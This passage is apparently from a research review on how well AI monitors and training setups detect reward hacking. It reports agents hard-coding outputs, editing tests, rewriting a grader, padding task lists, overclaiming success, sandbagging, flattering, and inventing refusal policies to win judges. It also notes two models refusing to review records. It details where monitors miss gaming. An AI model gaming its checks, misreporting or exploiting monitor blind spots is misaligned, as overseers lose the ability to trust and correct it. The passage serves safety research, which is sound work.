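| Evaluation gaming | Hard-coding the expected outputs | 1,976 | 79–92% |
| Environment exploitation | Changing a timeout so that a test passes | at most 43 | 54–72% |

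The top row fits the idea that obvious gaming is easy to catch, but the evidence is narrow because all 334 cases come from one dataset. It is built on an arithmetic game in which the agent can rewrite the test file, and a fixed rule labels an attempt as gaming when the rewritten file no longer checks which numbers the solution used. The monitors therefore recognised one trick in one file almost every time. The bottom row has only 43 cases, too few to conclude much, and its accuracy of 72 percent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 57 to 83 percent.

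Other detectors have more trouble with tampering. *HackTrace* (2026) reports that one detector caught 92 percent of shortcuts in code generation overall, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but only 71 percent when the agent could edit its tests.

The more important weakness is with records of agents that work through many steps with tools. Quan and colleagues found that the four monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets that contain such records, MALT and the Patronus TRACE benchmark, than on the rest. Qwen's accuracy, for example, fell from 96 to 80 percent. The loss was mostly in missed gaming, since detection rates dropped by 25 to 28 points. GPT-5 Nano, however, did better on the tool-use records.

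Long tool-use records may well be harder to monitor, but the two groups of datasets also differ in the kinds of gaming they contain, how researchers obtained it and who checked the labels. Quan and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes.

How can a monitor miss so much in two datasets and still have an AUROC of 0.96? MALT and TRACE supply a little under a fifth of the cases. Imagine a monitor that is perfect on the other four-fifths, where it gives gaming 90 and clean work 10, but has no idea about the remaining fifth and gives every record there a 50. The AUROC compares each gaming case with every clean case, whichever dataset they come from. A hard gaming case at 50 beats an easy clean case at 10, and a hard clean case at 50 loses to easy gaming at 90, so the monitor gets credit for both comparisons. Only when both cases come from the hard fifth does it have to guess, and if gaming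 is equally common in both groups that happens in one pair out of 25. The pooled AUROC is then

1 − 0.5/25 = 0.98,

although the monitor is guessing on every tool-use record. The real monitors were much better than that. On MALT and TRACE alone, Qwen's AUROC was 0.878. When Quan and colleagues gave each of the six datasets equal weight, Qwen's overall figure fell to 0.943 and Gemini, at 0.951, overtook it.

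They also trained a small model as a detector. When the test cases came from the same six datasets as the training cases, its AUROC was 0.997. When they held back one whole dataset at a time and tested on that, the average was 0.895, compared with 0.859 without training. On one held-back dataset, School of Reward Hacks, training lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729. The near-perfect score probably reflects features of particular datasets, such as recurring templates, at least as much as any general ability to detect gaming.

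### Same score, different cause

A harder test for a monitor is a record whose score is too high even though the AI system did not game it. A monitor that treats every inflated score as manipulation will flag many ordinary failures. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a small environment to test whether monitors can tell gaming from ordinary failure.

The agent must match each of four required orders to its delivery records. It sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. Two of its tools are deliberately too permissive. One lets it remove required orders from the list, and the other lets it mark an order complete without matching it to anything.

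A program, with no human judgement involved, then labels each episode in three steps:

1. It replays the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and confirms that they lead to the same final state.
2. Just before each action, it checks whether the agent is about to remove an unfinished required order or mark an unsupported one complete.
3. It repairs the final state, by putting removed orders back or clearing unsupported completion marks, and recalculates the score. If the score falls, the manipulation had raised it.

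Kezendirane shows what the repair adds with three scripted episodes, each with six required orders.

| What the agent did | Score | Really done | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six, got two quantities wrong and left the evidence off one entry | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Did three, then marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Did three, then took the other three off the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

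The score gap is 50 points in every case, so a check based only on the gap can't distinguish the honest failure from the gaming. The repair does distinguish them, because there is nothing to undo in the honest episode. The labels describe only behaviour, so an agent that removed an order out of confusion gets the same label as one that removed it to look better.

In the main experiment, an agent running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B produced 60 episodes. They included 14 attempts at gaming, 9 honest successes and 35 honest failures, of which 29 had inflated scores. Kezendirane gave the same records to several monitors, using two main prompts. The "narrow" prompt listed the two known tricks as the only ones that counted and required a checklist. The "broad" prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress.

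| Monitor | Gaming caught | Honest failures flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, broad prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, narrow prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Fixed rule | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

The AUROC here measures how well a monitor separates gaming from honest failures that had inflated scores, which is a harder test than most. Changing the prompt affected how readily the Llama monitor flagged runs, but didn't much improve its ability to tell the two apart. Gemini did better on the same inputs. It was also far better at the task itself, completing 9 of 10 clean runs compared with Llama's 2.

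The figures are imprecise because there were so few gaming episodes. The 95 percent intervals for AUROC overlap, running from 0.66 to 0.93 for Gemini and from 0.53 to 0.77 for Llama. However, Kezendirane set the pass mark before collecting the data, requiring an AUROC of at least 0.70 and no more than 20 percent of honest failures flagged. Gemini met it, but Llama with the broad prompt did not.

The fixed rule did best, but it checks for the same two actions that define the labels, so it was almost certain to do well. Kezendirane presents it as a reference rather than a competitor. Still, once a developer knows about a trick and can specify how it appears in the log, a few lines of code will find it more reliably than a language model will.

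Giving the Llama monitor more evidence did not help. When it also received a list of exactly what each action had changed, the monitor with the narrow prompt caught 13 gaming attempts instead of 10, but it flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10. In a later study with a different agent, the same monitor and prompt flagged 48 percent of 162 honest failures and 35 percent of 113 honest successes. In nearly all of those failures, the agent had done work but failed to mark it complete. Its score was therefore lower than its real progress, so the monitor can't have been reacting to an inflated score.

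That later study also has a headline AUROC of 0.75, but it is not worth quoting, and Kezendirane says outright that it carries no information. The new agent attempted gaming in only 4 episodes, and only one honest failure had an inflated score, so the figure means that the monitor ranked three of the four attempts correctly against that one failure.

### An exploit that no prompt named

In one trick that neither the prompts nor the rule mentioned, the agent adds orders to its list that the task never required, and completes those. Suppose it has finished two of the four required orders, for a score of 50 percent. If it then adds two others and handles them correctly, its score rises to four out of six, or 67 percent, even though it has made no further progress on the required work.

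Kezendirane scripted five episodes of this "scope padding". Gemini judged each one four times, under the narrow and broad prompts and with two amounts of evidence for each. It flagged none of them and never gave a suspicion score above 0.10. In 16 of the 20 judgements, it described the extra orders accurately but classified the episode as an incomplete task. Under the narrow prompt, this followed the instructions, which counted only the two named tricks. The broad prompt's definition of manipulation fits padding exactly, but Gemini still did not flag it, in one case on the grounds that the agent had not used the score to cover up its unfinished work.

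Catching none of five cases is weak evidence, because a monitor that catches 40 percent of such cases would still miss five in a row fairly often. Kezendirane therefore ran a replication, with the plan fixed in advance, on 25 new padding episodes and 25 honest failures with the same number of unfinished orders. Gemini again flagged no padding under any combination of prompt and evidence. By a keyword count, 82 of its 100 explanations of the padding episodes mentioned the extra work, including all 25 written with the broad prompt and the full action log. In that same condition, Gemini flagged 7 of the 25 honest failures, so a developer who relied on its flags would have investigated only innocent runs.

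Zero detections in 25 episodes is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 13 percent. The result also covers only one scripted trick in a toy environment and one model running with minimal reasoning, and the 25 episodes are variations on the same script.

To see that padding is gaming, a monitor has to work out what the score would have been without the extra orders, as the labelling program does. Gemini did not do this small calculation. Kezendirane suggests telling monitors to do it explicitly, but has not tested this. Gemini's verdict has some merit, since the extra orders were real and handled correctly, and an over-eager clerk might have done the same. This resemblance to ordinary diligence makes padding a fair example of subtle gaming. In the later study, a small agent padded its list unprompted in nine episodes, and in eight of them the padding did not improve its score,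 which looks more like confusion than strategy.

The weaker Llama monitor seemed to do much better. With the narrow prompt and the action log, it flagged all five of the original padding episodes, all 25 in the replication, and none of the 25 honest failures, which is a perfect result on the usual measures. But all 25 of its explanations described the agent as removing required orders from the list, when it had only added orders. Kezendirane guesses that the monitor reacts to any change in the list and misreads an addition as a removal.

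A monitor that flags the right cases for a false reason can still be a useful alarm, up to a point. The honest failures in the replication involved wrong quantities, not edits to the list, so the test doesn't show how Llama would treat an agent that edits its list for a good reason. A reviewer who compared the explanation with the log would also find that the alleged removal never happened, and might well dismiss a correct flag. The separation was no longer perfect when Kezendirane added the list of what each action had changed, because Llama then flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures as well.

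### Clear cases, comparisons and false claims of success

Monitors do well on more ordinary programming tasks, provided the gaming is clear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. It compared three ways of catching gaming: an AI judge that read the problem and the final program, an alarm for changes to the test files, and held-out tests. It found that the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that the held-out tests added little. Those tests flagged legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. They also missed three Claude Code programs that used a shortcut but passed both the visible and held-out tests.

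Much of the material was ambiguous. The tests for nine problems rejected valid answers. One of these problems asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1, so an agent can hardly pass without copying the answer. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine problems but on only 0.7 percent of the others. It is debatable, as Gabor and colleagues say, whether hard-coding was wrong in those four cases.

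Gabor and colleagues also keep a separate category for "heuristic" solutions, which they call misaligned but do not count as reward hacking. One program by Claude Code computes the answer properly for inputs up to size three and prints 0 for everything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably have the answer 0. Such programs made up 21 percent of Claude Code's attempts at the unambiguous problems, about ten times the share with hard-coded answers. The AI judge's good results therefore cover the smaller and more obvious part of the problem.

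The experiment also doesn't give a real detection rate, because the researchers didn't check every case. They reviewed by hand 27 cases that at least one detector had flagged or that looked like successful heuristics, spot-checked some of the others, and assumed the rest were clean. They thought a bad solution was unlikely to pass every test and also get past the judge, which is a reasonable assumption for blatant gaming but less so for subtle gaming.

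Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian tested whether monitors do better when they can compare records, using Patronus TRACE, the set of multi-step coding records on which Quan's monitors performed poorly. By Kezendirane's account, the best model detected 63 percent of the gaming with comparison and 45 percent without it. A shortcut that looks plausible on its own may stand out next to nine attempts that took longer and did more. The result also depended heavily on the ratio of clean to gaming records. If most of the attempts contain the same shortcut, the honest one stands out instead, and a developer watching a real system doesn't know the ratio.

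Overselling seems to be harder still to detect. Advani (2026) tested whether AI judges could recognise false claims of success, where an agent reports finishing a task but the system's state contradicts it. As Kezendirane summarises the results, no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on one benchmark or 0.54 on another, which is close to guessing. The judges relied on surface features, such as a confident closing message or a large number of actions, and gave too little weight to what had changed in the system. Simple statistical classifiers, some based on little more than word frequencies, did better.

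The 0.54 and the 0.96 on RH-Detect aren't quite comparable, since the tasks and models differ and a false claim of success may be an honest mistake. Still, one would expect a drop if monitors mostly recognise suspicious actions, because an agent can oversell its work without taking any.

### With and without the reasoning text

Much of what a monitor reads is the agent's own commentary. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports how well an AI judge performs without that commentary on Terminal-Wrench, a public dataset of agents working at a computer's command line. The dataset's creators told agents to hack their tasks, then prepared versions of the records with progressively less of the agents' text.

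| What the judge reads | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the instruction to hack | 0.968 | 82% |
| Reasoning, rewritten to remove references to hacking | 0.947 | 62% |
| Commands and their outputs only | 0.917 | 44% |

Comparing 62 with 44 percent is fairer than comparing 82 with 44 percent, the fall that Belenky and colleagues emphasise. The records in the top row include the instruction to hack, which is close to a written confession and which no real record would contain. Even the fall from 62 to 44 percent may overstate the effect, because agents ordered to cheat probably discuss it more freely than agents that drift into it. The rewriting was also imperfect, as an AI check found that about a third of the rewritten records still referred to the agent's assigned role.

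Belenky and colleagues trained a much smaller detector that costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much to run as the judge. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 83 percent of the hacks with the reasoning included and 9 percent without it. A version trained on actions alone caught 23 percent. This version detected commands that search for the checking program or for hidden answers. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing and reading files, which honest agents do all the time.

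Other tests found that reasoning text matters less. METR reports that it made little difference to detecting reward hacking in MALT, probably because the hack is in the code. It mattered a lot for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms and the output may show nothing unusual. In Quan and colleagues' tests, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950, left GPT-5 Nano's unchanged, and raised a small Qwen model's from 0.779 to 0.849. Presumably the extra text distracted the small model more than it helped.

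These findings conflict less than they appear to. On Terminal-Wrench, the judge's AUROC fell by 0.03 between the second row and the third, about as much as Qwen Flash's fell in Quan's test. At a strict threshold, however, the same change lowered the judge's detection rate by 18 points. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle, so a drop that looks negligible in AUROC can matter a good deal in practice.

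Monitors may also have less useful text to read in future. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

### Catching nearly everything, and the false alarms

The most favourable result for monitors is also one of the latest. In 2025 METR found that the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the labelled cases in MALT when they wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean ones. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test as a pilot with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to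 review the records.)

Hall and Thompson's example of a successful detection is very obvious. OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves programming problems, found that it shared a software library with the grader, and rewrote the scoring function so that every submission passed. Its chain of thought included a statement that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct. Every model they tested as a monitor flagged this case, but the monitors missed some trickier ones.

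Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of it, because catching more cases also means sifting through more false alarms.

The second half of that conclusion needs some care. If a monitor flags a share r of all records, has a detection rate q and a false-alarm rate f, the share of records with gaming is

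p = (r − f)/(q − f).

Suppose the monitor had a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on the labelled examples, and it flags 6 percent of new records. The estimated share of new records that contain gaming is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or about 1.1 percent. If the false-alarm rate on the new records is really 4 percent, the estimate doubles to (0.06 − 0.04)/(0.95 − 0.04), or about 2.2 percent. When gaming is rare, the estimate depends mostly on how closely the new clean records resemble the clean records in the test. If the new gaming is subtler than the labelled gaming, the monitor detects less than 95 percent of it, and the estimate is too low.

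Real records can also be much longer than those used in tests. Some of the transcripts that METR reviewed after a 2026 incident involving the company Hugging Face ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read. Quan and colleagues excluded records longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of the 572 MALT cases. Kezendirane cites a finding by Martin and Roger that leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Monitors that score well on short records may therefore do worse on long ones, where developers most need them.

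### Who found the labelled cases

Detection rates from this kind of test cover only gaming that people had already recognised. METR found its spontaneous cases by looking for abnormally high scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and using automated classifiers. People then confirmed each case. Gaming that raised a score by a believable amount and left no such words in the record was unlikely to be included.

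METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler strategies. It regards strong results on MALT as neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. It also estimates that 6 percent of the 8,229 records it presumed clean without review, or about 490, are mislabelled. That is several times the number of spontaneous cases it confirmed, though many of the mislabelled records may involve something other than gaming, such as giving up early. METR scored its monitors only on reviewed records, so these errors did not distort its figures.

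When labellers miss some of the gaming in a test set, the test can favour the worse monitor. Suppose 100 records in a collection contain gaming and the labellers recognised 60 of them. Monitor A flags 57 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40. Monitor B flags the same 57 and none of the other 40. Both get a measured detection rate of 95 percent, although their true rates are 65 and 57 percent. Monitor A's 8 extra catches count as false alarms because those records are labelled clean, so the test ranks A below B.

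Researchers can produce examples of gaming themselves instead of relying on those people happened to notice. This guarantees correct labels but also limits the kinds of gaming covered, because a model told to cheat tends to do so in the ways its prompt suggests. About 85 percent of the cases in Quan and colleagues' test come from datasets whose gaming examples were written on request. Kezendirane cites work by Li and colleagues in which monitors trained on such examples often failed to detect gaming that had arisen during a model's training.

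People can disagree about whether an action counts as gaming even when it is in plain view. For *HackTrace*, an outside annotator checked 305 records without seeing the existing labels and disagreed with nine of them. Agreement was high, but five of the nine were edits to the test file that the annotator did not consider shortcuts, even though editing tests is the usual example of obvious gaming.

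Monitor prompts have the same bias towards known tricks. NIST gives its AI reviewers a list of known cheating risks for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and adds an "other" category for the rest. That category is sensible, but it may not help much by itself. Kezendirane's prompts also included an "other gaming" category, and Gemini still treated padding as unfinished work.

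Planting an unfamiliar trick, as Kezendirane did, better tests how a monitor handles gaming it has not been warned about, but someone still has to think of the trick first. The small agent padded its own list in nine episodes without being prompted, and those episodes were labelled as gaming only because Kezendirane had already written a separate check for padding. Without that check, they would have been labelled clean, and a monitor that caught all nine would have been scored as raising nine false alarms.

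## Training experiments with a known flaw in the grader

Kezendirane planted a trick in the records that monitors read. Researchers can also plant a flaw in the grader and train a model against that grader. The model has to find the exploit by itself, but the researchers already know what it is, so they can count how often the model uses it.

Researchers use graders with known flaws because in ordinary training nobody knows the true quality of an open-ended answer. An AI judge often scores such answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the score rises whether the answers improve or merely suit the judge better. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by having a stronger judge regrade medical answers every 20 training steps. The training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31 percent around step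 240 and then fell. But the stronger judge cost 20 times as much to run, and it is also an AI model with faults.

### A judge with one planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL around planted flaws. They treat a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

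Gaming occurs when training raises the bias term in a judge's score while true quality stays flat or falls. With a real judge, nobody can observe either term, and the bias term combines many preferences. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even strong models were highly susceptible to several of them.

CHERRL therefore uses two judges, both running on the model Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the clean score. The other looks only for one planted feature and returns b = 1 if the feature is present and b = 0 if it isn't. The model's reward is

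reward = clean score + α × b,

with α = 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 that contains the feature earns 1.1, more than a perfect answer without it.

Wang and colleagues planted four biases:

- The lexical bias rewards particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free to ask".
- The format bias rewards a fixed three-part structure.
- The tone bias rewards blessings and similar warm closing remarks.
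- The self-praise bias rewards statements that commend the answer itself.

Similar preferences arise even when no one plants them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge could give high rubric scores to answers that claimed to be correct. The goblin habit described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an example from a real product.

The experiments used prompts from VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which consists of medical questions. There was one training run for each combination of planted bias and prompt set, eight in total. Every run trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards.

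Wang and colleagues dated the start of gaming to the step at which two measures were both above their thresholds. The first is the average gap between the reward and the clean score. An answer earns either 0.5 or nothing for the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20 percent of answers earned the bonus. The second is the share of the highest-scoring answers that use the shortcut, according to a fixed text search. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15 to 30 percent, and used the starting step that came up most often.

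Six of the eight runs showed gaming. Gaming didn't appear with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, probably because the model rarely produced those features there.

| Prompts and bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
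| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

### Which flaws a model finds first

The odds ratio in the last column measures whether a feature tends to accompany good work. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 steps, before gaming began, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. Then

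odds ratio = (odds of the feature in successful answers) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers).

A ratio of 1 means no association. The self-praise bias on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.53, which is what you would get if, for example, self-praise appeared in 10 percent of unsuccessful answers and about 5.6 percent of successful ones.

The model exploited features sooner when their ratios were higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, training on the clean score makes the feature more common, so the model receives the bonus more often. Self-praise accompanied bad answers, so training on the clean score discouraged it for hundreds of steps.

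The order is perfect within each set of prompts, but each set has only three runs, and both would line up like this by chance one time in 36. The highest ratios are also barely above 1, so there is better evidence that association with bad work delays gaming than that association with good work speeds it up. The ratio isn't very stable either. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 when Wang and colleagues varied α.

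If the finding holds up, training will tend to exploit subtle flaws before obvious ones. The model took 68 steps to settle on adding a polite closing line, which looks like part of a good medical answer, and more than 450 to settle on congratulating itself, which a reader notices.

Frequency may explain part of the pattern, because the odds ratio ignores how common a feature is. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict exploitation from frequency directly. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems against AI judges that sometimes accept nonsense, such as an answer consisting of a single opening bracket. Before training, they calculated each pattern's "exposure", the number of times per training step that the model could expect a reward for it:

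exposure = answers per step × rate at which the model writes the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it.

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the model writes 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.5, or about 5.1. A pattern that the model writes only 0.3 percent of the time has an exposure of about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time.

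In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it started with the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where an accepted trick earns much more reward than the usual failed attempt.

The untrained model almost never wrote these blatant patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first had to teach it to write them. But the formula does not depend on how an exploit looks. In CHERRL, nearly every occurrence of the planted feature earns the bonus, so exposure depends mostly on how often the model writes it. A habit that already appears in a tenth of ordinary answers would start with much higher exposure than an outlandish trick.

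Once gaming began, its speed varied too. The lexical bias on HealthBench went from 20 to 60 percent of answers in 18 steps. The format bias took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, and changing the size of the bonus made no difference. Wang and colleagues think the small model had trouble producing the structure. When they asked it to do so directly, the model did so 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

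### What the gaming cost

After training, Wang and colleagues tested the models on HealthBench and on general benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares pairs of answers. The next table gives the results for the models trained on HealthBench prompts.

| Model | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 47.4 | 10.6 |
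| Lexical bias | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Tone bias | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Self-praise bias | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Self-praise did the most damage, leaving the model well below where it started. The other two cases are closer to what subtle gaming might look like in practice. Clean training gained 4.6 points on HealthBench, and the model trained with the tone bias gained 0.4. A developer who had no clean run to compare it with would have seen no decline, only a disappointing result. (Each row appears to come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.)

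On Arena-Hard, the tone and lexical models scored about the same as the clean model. For VerInstruct, the self-praise model scored lower than the clean model on a test of instruction following (23.7 compared with 33.3) but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 compared with 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the shortcut happened to suit Arena-Hard's judge.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge that reasons before it scores. The model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy prohibiting it, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, these refusals won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also got high scores from the larger judge that Liu and colleagues used as their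 standard of true quality.

This matters for CHERRL because its clean score also comes from an AI judge. Two of the researchers regraded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is fairly close, but the judge could still have grown more lenient towards the model's answers as training continued.

### Dating the gaming from a training log

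Researchers can also use CHERRL to test whether an AI agent can find when gaming starts without seeing the clean score. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log, which contains the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores for each step. The agent can read samples, count words and phrases, run its own calculations and keep a list of hypotheses.

The better of two versions missed the six onsets by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of these, though the version's estimate for that run, step 383, fell within the range that the different thresholds gave. It was off by 4 to 16 steps on each of the other five runs. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs missed by totals of 198 to 420 steps.

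A simpler monitor read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed points in training and judged each point separately. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs, all on HealthBench, and showing it the scores did not help. One would expect this if the evidence lies in the change over time. For example, ending a medical answer with "feel free to ask" is unremarkable unless almost every answer in the log comes to end that way.

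In its successful searches, the agent looked at early, middle and late answers, picked out a feature that had become more common, counted it at intervals to find where it began to rise, and then read that stretch closely. In one search it dated the "feel free" habit to step 91, which matched the reference onset. A different model, which Wang and colleagues tried during development, compared only the beginning and end of a run. It correctly concluded that gaming had occurred but dated the onset to the last step, 631, when the reference was 116.

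Wang and colleagues report results only for runs in which gaming had occurred, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent was better at identifying when gaming began than at explaining it. One version placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described the shortcut as a format template. The successful searches mainly involved wording, structure or templates, which leave visible traces. Wang and colleagues caution that the same strategy may not work for every kind of gaming that involves meaning, which may require stronger outside evaluation or human reviewers.

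### When good work and gaming get the same score

Gaming is difficult to catch by inspecting suspiciously high scores, as Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They studied three known weaknesses of graders: rewarding flattery, rewarding length, and using coding tests that the model can see. One model, the Hacker, learned to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being detected. A second, the Auditor, learned to recognise the Hacker's answers from the reward model's internal activity.

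Genuine and exploitative answers overlapped at scores above 0.85. In that range, the sample included 32 genuine and 74 exploitative answers for the flattery task, 10 and 109 for length, and 2 and 303 for code. A very high score was therefore a warning sign, but any cut-off that removed the exploitative answers would also have removed the best genuine ones, especially in the flattery task.

They then took 500 answers of each kind from this region. The average scores were 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploitative ones, because they had chosen answers with similar scores. GPT-4, which read only the text, rated the genuine answers 0.78 on average and the exploitative ones 0.34. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21, so the reward model's internal activity contained information that was missing from its final score.

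When the model gamed the coding tests, its score diverged from its true performance early and abruptly, but with flattery the two rose together for a long time before diverging. A developer who checked true performance only early in training would have caught the code gaming but missed the flattery, because performance on that task was still improving.

Training the Auditor on obvious gaming, in code, did little to help it detect flattery or excessive length. Detection transferred fairly well between flattery and excessive length, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUROC between either of these and code gaming was only 0.55 to 0.62, not far above guessing. However, training the Hacker only on code raised the rate at which it flattered users from 36.2 to 58.7 percent.

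The method needs access to the reward model's internals. Its Auditor also learns to recognize genuine quality mainly from answers that people preferred, so if the raters liked being flattered, it might well learn to treat flattery as quality. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

Gaming does not always show up in ordinary performance figures. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained language models in four environments with loopholes. The models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to claim that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score field they could reach. In some cases the usual performance measure stayed level or improved as the shortcut spread. Other models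 trained on the first model's answers also picked up some of the shortcuts.

### What a planted flaw leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which flaw to look for. To check CHERRL's onset dates, five of its authors read 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from, and all five gave the same label to 85 of them. But they were working from a definition of the shortcut, whereas a developer with a real judge would first have to guess that "empower" was the word to count.

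Some tests search for a whole class of flaws instead of a single one. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a test that changes an answer's layout while keeping its content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and checks whether the score drops. The test also changes the content while keeping the layout, and flags possible gaming when layout explains too much of the score. Combined with two other checks, it found 78.6 percent of the cases that human annotators had labelled as gaming, and 74.2 percent of its flags were correct. Changing the layout won't expose an answer whose content is the problem, though.

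Flaws that researchers did not plant are often of that kind. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with ordinary AI judges and compared the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models. They looked at criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as satisfied. On medical questions with a weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

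The judge's errors were about evenly divided between three types: it accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, that only implied what the criterion required, or that said something related but different. For example, a criterion might require an answer to name a drug and warn against taking it with alcohol, and the judge might give credit for the name alone. No single word or layout identifies these errors. The mix of errors also barely changed during training, so an agent comparing early and late answers would find more of the same errors and no new habit to count.

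Whether training improved the answers depended on how the three stronger models judged them. When they applied the medical rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. The rubrics gave about 90 percent of their weight to things an answer should contain and very little to things it should avoid. CHERRL avoids this disagreement by using its clean score as the definition of quality.

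The models in the experiments with planted flaws are also small. CHERRL's has 4 billion parameters, and Beigi and colleagues' have 7 or 8 billion. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same rise in wrongly credited criteria with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, which is some evidence that the problem doesn't disappear with size, but those are still far smaller than the leading commercial models. The format bias spread slowly in CHERRL, apparently because the model struggled to write the structure that the bias rewarded. A stronger model would probably struggle less, and might also find flaws that a small model would miss.

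## Training experiments that penalise detected gaming

The experiments with planted flaws mostly let gaming continue, but a developer who detects it during training will want to stop it. The simplest way is to subtract reward from every attempt that a monitor flags. If flags then become rare, the model may have stopped gaming, or it may still be gaming in ways that the monitor doesn't detect.

When training penalises the gaming that a monitor flags, the number of flags can fall because the model games less or because it games in ways the monitor misses. Telling these apart requires a count of gaming that doesn't depend on that monitor. In coding tasks, researchers usually get one by running the model's program on tests that the model can neither see nor change.

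### A penalty that moved the gaming elsewhere

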